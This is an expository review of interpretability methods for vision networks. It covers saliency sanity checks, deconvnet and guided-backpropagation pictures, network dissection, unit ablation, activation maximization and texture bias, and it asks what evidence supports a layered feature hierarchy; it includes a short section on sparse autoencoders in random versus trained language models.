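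In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to networks that name objects and draw boxes around them. They randomized three detectors from the last layers downward and inspected the maps for 15 images. Their score adds or subtracts a point for each of six visual traits, such as whether the random network's map looks like an edge drawing, and adds one more point if any trait counts in the method's favour, so the maximum is 7.

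| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the backward ReLU never applies and guided backpropagation behaves like the gradient map. Its top score is therefore not evidence about the guided rule. In Faster R-CNN, the random network's maps contained a checkerboard pattern, which raised the structural similarity even though the pattern had shifted.

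The paper also shows how much the result depends on the criterion for passing. According to its discussion, every method passes the weight test, while according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 produces maps that pass both the weight test and the label test. One of the six traits is a change in the range of values before rescaling, which guided backpropagation can satisfy through a change in brightness alone.

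Vision transformers divide an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, restrict this mixing so that each logit is a sum of contributions from individual patches, which form the map. When they randomized the network from the top, the correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They take this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

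Because the contributions add up to the logit by construction, the architecture supports that conclusion even though the test can't. The remaining correlation is not a concern. Randomizing only the final layer leaves each patch's internal values unchanged, and patches with large values tend to receive large contributions whatever the weights are. Binder and colleagues said a faithful map should have this kind of similarity.

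### Random baselines for language models

Researchers have applied the same comparison to sparse autoencoders, which produce no heat maps. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers in every layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild this list from a few entries of a much larger dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that latents correspond to concepts the model has learned. To check, they have a second language model describe the texts in which a latent is active, then score how well the description predicts where else it is active.

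In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies with random weights, and on a control in which every occurrence of a token received fresh random numbers as input. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored visibly higher.

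But the latents differed. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads across tokens. A latent that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represented more abstract features. In the random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to describe, which explains their good scores.

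So the fault is at least partly in the score rather than the autoencoder, whereas guided backpropagation's pictures themselves stay the same. The study's title changed accordingly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under the earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers".

Other experiments found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose description scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is a special case, because rare words already correspond to specific meanings and a random network largely preserves them. In chess, a useful concept such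 as a knight fork need not correspond to any rare symbol in the input, so a model has to compute it.

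## What remains of the evidence for a feature hierarchy

Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and combinations of edges and colours in their deconvnet pictures of layer 2, and textures, such as mesh patterns and text, in those of layer 3. Layer 4 pictures were more class-specific, with dog faces and birds' legs. In layer 5 they saw entire objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. They concluded that the pictures "show the hierarchical nature of the features in the network".

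This became the standard account. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) repeats it, although it also remarks that the pictures seem to emphasize the edges of the input image and that their interpretation is subjective. As an argument, the account has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A neuron's picture shows what excites the neuron.
2. The pictures become more complex from one layer to the next.
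3. Therefore, the network builds complex features out of simple ones.

A deconvnet or guided backpropagation image hardly changes when we select another neuron in a deep layer, which is a serious problem for the claim that the image shows what excites the neuron. Even if these images are poor evidence for a feature hierarchy, one may still exist, and we need other evidence to decide whether it does.

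### What the search had already found

Zeiler and Fergus made their pictures from the nine patches that activated each feature map most strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a photograph chosen this way already shows what the neuron responds to before the backward pass.

If one photograph in ten shows a dog, the chance that nine random photographs all show dogs is one in a billion. So if a feature map's nine strongest patches all contain dog faces, the map must respond to something dog faces have in common, and we can see this from the patches alone.

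We can't tell from the patches which common property matters. It could be the fur, the dark eyes or the whole face. Zeiler and Fergus thought the backward pictures could show which. In one layer 5 example, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the pictures emphasized the grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that this feature map responds to grass and not to the objects in front of it.

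A backward pass would be most useful in cases like this, but it is also hard to trust here because another feature map at the same place might have produced the same pictures of grass. We could check by running the backward pass from a second feature map for the same nine patches, or by covering the grass and measuring how much the activation falls.

Zeiler and Fergus tested three other photographs by moving a grey square across each one and recording the total activity of the layer 5 feature map that had responded most strongly. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the activity fell when the square covered the dog's face. In a photograph of a car, the feature map responded to text on the car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. The activity fell when the square covered the area shown in the backward picture, and they considered this to validate the other backward pictures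 too.

The covering test is good evidence about these three feature maps, since it measures their responses. It is weaker evidence for the pictures, because an outline drawing of the dog's face made from a different feature map would have matched the result just as well.

The clarity of the pictures doesn't count as independent evidence either. In a footnote to the 2014 conference version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus report also trying the ReLU mask from the forward pass in place of the backward ReLU. This change would have brought the method close to the true derivative, but the pictures were "significantly less clear". They chose the rule that gave clear pictures, so we would expect clear pictures whatever the neurons detect.

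### Larger windows and less specific pictures

Larger receptive fields partly explain why the pictures grow more complex in higher layers. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a layer 1 neuron covers a window 7 pixels wide. After pooling, each value depends on a window 11 pixels wide, and neighbouring windows are 4 pixels apart. A layer 2 filter spans five of these values, so it covers 11 + 4 · 4 = 27 pixels. The same calculation gives widths of 75, 107 and 139 pixels for layers 3, 4 and 5.

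A 27-pixel window in a 224-pixel photograph rarely has room for more than an edge, a corner or a bit of texture, while a 139-pixel window can hold a whole dog. If we cut random windows of these sizes from photographs and traced the outlines in them, without using a network, the larger drawings would also look more complex.

The pictures also become less specific to the neuron with depth. In layer 1, the picture is the neuron's own filter, so it is completely specific. Each further layer adds a backward ReLU between the neuron and the pixels. In the earlier calculation for wide random layers, the signals from two neurons become more alike at each backward ReLU, which gives a rough idea of the effect. The last two columns of this table are calculations and don't come from Zeiler and Fergus.

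| Layer | What Zeiler and Fergus saw | Window (pixels) | Estimated cosine between two neurons' pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the filters themselves | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | corners, edges with colours | 27 | 0.32 |
| 3 | textures, text | 75 | 0.49 |
| 4 | dog faces, birds' legs | 107 | 0.60 |
| 5 | entire objects | 139 | 0.68 |

The cosines are for networks with random weights, and the similarity can be higher in trained ones. But the trend matches Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that the problem is worst for deep neurons. The pictures are therefore reasonable evidence for edges and corners in the lowest layers, which few people dispute, and weakest as evidence for object parts and whole objects, the more interesting part of the claim.

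The theoretical window overstates how much of the image a neuron uses. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that influence within the window approaches a bell-shaped distribution, and that the effective area is only a fraction of the window. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues measured the effective area directly in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They took the photographs that most strongly activated a feature map, made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a small patch in a different place on each copy, and recorded where covering changed the activation.

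They did this for two networks with the same architecture, one trained to name objects in ImageNet and the other to name scenes, such as bedrooms and bookstores, in the Places dataset.

| Width of the window in pixels | pool1 | pool2 | conv3 | conv4 | pool5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 19 | 67 | 99 | 131 | 195 |
| Measured, ImageNet network | 17.9 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 60.4 | 70.3 |
| Measured, Places network | 17.8 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 60.0 | 72.0 |

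The measured windows grow about fourfold, compared with tenfold in theory, so window size has a smaller effect than the architecture alone suggests. The windows are also nearly identical in the two networks, which learned different tasks. Yet the networks have different features in their upper layers, so window size does not determine what the neurons respond to.

### Comparing layers without backward pictures

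Zhou and colleagues ran 200,000 photographs, about half of single objects and half of scenes, through two networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places. At pool2, the photographs with the highest average activation were similar for both networks. At fc7, the second-highest fully connected layer, 78 of the top 100 photographs for the ImageNet network came from ImageNet, compared with 24 of the top 100 for the Places network. The upper layers had specialized in what each network was trained to recognize.

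To identify what each feature map responds to, online workers looked at the 60 images that activated it most, with the most active region highlighted. They named a common theme, marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to objects and scenes. For about 60% of the feature maps in each layer, more than 75% of the images fitted the theme. Among these maps, simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones.

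Window size could still influence the workers, since a small region is easier to label as a line than as a car. The comparison between the networks is therefore more convincing than the trend within either one. The Places network had more detectors for objects and scenes, while the ImageNet network had more for object parts, especially around conv4. The windows were the same size in both networks, so this difference must come from training.

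*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced most of the human judgement with a measurement. It used images in which people had outlined 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts and objects. For each feature map, the researchers marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how well they overlapped with each concept, using intersection over union (IoU). A feature map counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

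This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the marked places cover just 0.5% of all positions. If dogs cover 5% of the image area, a feature map that marks only dogs can't score above 0.5/5 = 0.1. Two regions of equal size, by contrast, reach the threshold when they share only about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues also report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

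In AlexNet, Network Dissection found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts in the fifth. Its list of concepts contains no corners or edge directions, so it can't test what Zeiler and Fergus said about layer 2. Human raters accepted only 37% of its labels for interpretable feature maps in the first layer, compared with 71% in the fifth.

Bau and colleagues examined versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or to add colour to black-and-white ones. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors in the fifth layer, so large windows alone are not enough to produce many object detectors.

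In the other comparison, 256 random mixtures replaced the 256 feature maps of a trained AlexNet's fifth layer. For two feature maps a and b, the mixtures could be (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The mixing loses no information, because a later layer could undo it. But if a responds to dogs and b to wheels, the mixtures match neither concept as well as the originals do. After the mixing, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

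By Bau and colleagues' measure, single feature maps and mixtures differ a great deal. Yet in the 2016 experiment, a random mixture of neurons gave almost the same backward picture as a single neuron. The neurons do respond to different things, but the backward pictures don't show it. Bau and colleagues cite an earlier study that had claimed roughly that single neurons have no particular meaning, and the similarity of the pictures doesn't support that claim.

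Counting detectors in this way can also miss features. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations, it was about as accurate as without it (50.5% against 50.0%) but had significantly fewer detectors. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to mix the feature maps, as they did in their experiment. A concept can then be present in a layer without a feature map of its own.

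Some evidence for a progression through the layers doesn't depend on single neurons. Zeiler and Fergus trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer to recognize new sets of object classes. On Caltech-256, accuracy rose from 24.6% with layer 1 to 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7. This shows that higher layers make the classes easier to separate, but not which features they use.

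They also tested directly for object parts, using five photographs of dogs. When they covered the same eye or the nose in all five, the output of layer 5 changed more consistently from dog to dog than when they covered random places. Their measure of inconsistency was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for random places. In layer 7, the difference nearly disappeared. Five photographs are very few, but the result is consistent with the upper convolutional layers representing object parts.

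Comparisons with the brain also support an order among the layers. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) notes that, in earlier studies, shallow layers of vision models tended to match early visual cortex and deeper layers higher visual regions. In the paper's own data, one region matched features from several depths instead of a single best layer. A match between layers and brain regions doesn't show whether each layer builds its features from those of the layer below.

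### Whether the network uses its detectors

A feature map can match a concept without affecting the network's decision. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this objection to network dissection, and adds that only about a quarter of the concepts on the list match any feature map.

We can find out by switching feature maps off. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), switching off a single map that responds to beds lowers a scene classifier's accuracy, averaged over all classes, only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but makes it much worse at recognizing scenes with beds.

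In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran larger tests of this kind on a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. In its last convolutional layer, the feature maps matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part. Two layers earlier, the feature maps matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. So in this network, the number of part detectors peaked in an earlier layer than the number of object detectors.

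For each scene class, they ranked the 512 feature maps of the last convolutional layer by how much switching off each one reduced accuracy for that class. The four most important for "ski resort" were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when they switched off several at once, without retraining the network.

| Feature maps switched off | Ski resort or not (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
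|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network recognized ski resorts almost as well with only 20 of the layer's 512 feature maps as with all of them, and hardly at all without those 20. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 feature maps most important to a class lowered the accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average. These results answer the objection about function for the layer as a whole. They support the labels less directly, because switching off a "snow" detector shows that the feature map matters, but not that it matters because it detects snow.

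Researchers disagree about whether these feature maps should be called "object detectors". *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, including feature maps that others had described as object detectors. Even the most selective maps missed many examples of their objects, responded to many other things, or both. The paper concludes that image classification networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

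Much of this disagreement may come from how rare each object is. Bau and colleagues found a feature map in the scene classifier that separates airplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of its success rates on airplanes and on everything else. Suppose both rates are 85.6% and the classifier is shown 100,000 photographs spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, two of which are airplanes. The feature map would respond to 171 of the 200 airplanes and to about 14,400 other photographs, so only about one response in 85 would be to an airplane.

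By itself, this would be a very poor airplane detector, but it does carry information about airplanes that later layers can combine with other evidence. The results therefore count against a hierarchy that ends in one reliable neuron per object, though both studies are still consistent with one in which many imperfect features jointly indicate an object.

### Pictures that start without a photograph

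Activation maximization is another way to make a picture for a neuron. In the version that Simonyan and colleagues used for logits, a program looks for the image I that maximizes

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the logit and λ sets the penalty for large pixel values. The program starts with a blank image, computes the derivative with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises the total, and repeats.

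Mahendran and Vedaldi's criticism of backward pictures does not apply to activation maximization, because activation maximization has no photograph to copy. A second reason they give is that each step includes a new forward pass, so the recorded masks and switches change with the image and move away from their initial values, and the neuron itself determines what they become.

A neuron that takes a weighted sum of two pixels shows the difference. If its weights are (3, −1) and λ is 0.5, the best image is (3, −1), the same as the weights. For a neuron with weights (−1, 3), the best image is (−1, 3), so the method correctly gives the two neurons different images.

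But a picture that is specific to a neuron can still mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) took a neuron that responds to feathers and added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the feather response for photographs and the response of a donut neuron for synthetic images. Activation maximization feeds the network only synthetic images, so it produces a picture of a donut. Adding such circuits for every class in Inception-V1 lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

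Nobody is likely to have altered an ordinary network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They made a picture for each class by activation maximization and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations caused by a synthetic picture of a cat were about as similar to those caused by a photograph of a cat as the activations caused by a photograph of an airplane would be.

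Some difference in the lowest layers would be harmless, because a synthetic cat can have unusual colours and edges and still have the right parts. But the low scores continue into layers that earlier work had described as responding to object parts, which makes it hard to use such pictures to show that a network recognizes cats in photographs by their parts. The test covers only pictures for the final layer, so it doesn't show how well the method works for neurons in the middle layers.

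Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which images give a neuron's highest and lowest responses generally isn't enough to predict its response to other images. For example, two neurons could take an input x between 0 and 1. The first responds with x, and the second stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and then rises to 1. Both respond least at x = 0 and most at x = 1, but at x = 0.8 their responses are 0.8 and 0.

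The nine strongest patches share this limitation because they show only the top of a neuron's activation range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using activation maximization to form hypotheses, not confirm them, and always combining it with other methods, such as examples from the data.

### Building complex features out of simple ones

To show that a network builds its late features from its early ones, one has to look at the weights between them. Evidence that early layers respond to edges and late layers to objects wouldn't show this, even if it were perfect.

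Chris Olah and colleagues did this for InceptionV1 in *Zoom In* (2020), which began a series of studies of circuits, small groups of connected neurons. One neuron they examined responds to cars and has strong connections to neurons in the layer below that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise its activity when they appear in the upper part of its filter and lower it when they appear in the bottom part, while wheels do the reverse.

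In a simplified version, suppose the neuron's weights for windows are +2 at the top and −2 at the bottom, and its weights for wheels are −2 at the top and +2 at the bottom. A car the right way up, with windows above wheels, gives 2 + 2 = 4. An upside-down car gives −2 − 2 = −4, which the ReLU sets to zero. The neuron responds to the parts only in the right arrangement, which is what "building complex features out of simple ones" should mean.

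This is the most direct evidence for Zeiler and Fergus's conclusion, and it doesn't use backward pictures. The names of the parts still depend partly on activation maximization and example photographs, so some of the doubts about those methods apply here too. The examples also cover only a small part of the network. The hierarchy isn't tidy either, because in the next layer the car feature is spread over many neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

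Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017), in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, found no sign that neurons in upper layers respond first to textures and later to objects as a network trains. In an AlexNet learning to recognize scenes, object and part detectors began to appear in the fifth layer after about 10,000 training steps, or roughly one pass through the data, without having been texture detectors before. One feature map did switch from detecting roads to detecting cars. The feature hierarchy, if there is one, therefore describes differences between layers rather than stages that each neuron goes through during training.

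There is also indirect evidence that depth matters. When Zeiler and Fergus removed two middle convolutional layers from AlexNet and retrained it, the error rate of its first guess rose from 40.5% to 45.4%. Removing the two hidden fully connected layers instead raised it to 44.8%. Removing all four raised it to 71.3%, and the error on the training photographs was just as high, so a network with so few layers could not learn even its training data. These results don't show what the missing layers had contributed.

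### Textures and small patches

The claim that the hierarchy ends in whole objects has the weakest support. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People usually called this a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify it as an elephant. Training on images with altered textures could make the networks rely more on shape, so the bias towards texture comes more from the training data than from the architecture.

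Work by Zhou, Bau and Torralba suggests how easily we can mistake a texture for an object. When they retrained an ImageNet network to recognize scenes, a detector for white dogs became a detector for waterfalls, and one for the colour green became one for baseball fields. They noticed that some feature maps still preferred similar colours or textures despite their new labels. A feature map whose nine strongest patches all show white dogs may therefore be responding to something white and shaggy rather than to dogs.

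Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify photographs without using whole objects. Their network, BagNet, computes the evidence for each class separately in each small patch of a photograph, then combines this evidence without using the patches' positions. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among BagNet's top five predictions for 87.6% of the photographs.

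Zeiler and Fergus's single network reached 83.5% on the same measure. Its layer 2 neurons, in which they saw corners and edges, have windows of 27 pixels, not much smaller than BagNet's patches. So a network can outperform theirs on ImageNet without any neuron whose window covers an entire keyboard or dog, unless the object is very small in the photograph. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network recognizes whole objects.

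Brendel and Bethge suggest that ordinary deep networks may work much as BagNet does, and owe their advantage over older methods mostly to better fine-tuning. BagNet's accuracy alone can't establish this, because two networks can reach similar scores by different means, and the car neuron in InceptionV1 does depend on how parts are arranged. BagNet is also consistent with building features in stages, because it is a variant of ResNet-50 and its many layers can still combine edges into textures and small parts within each patch.
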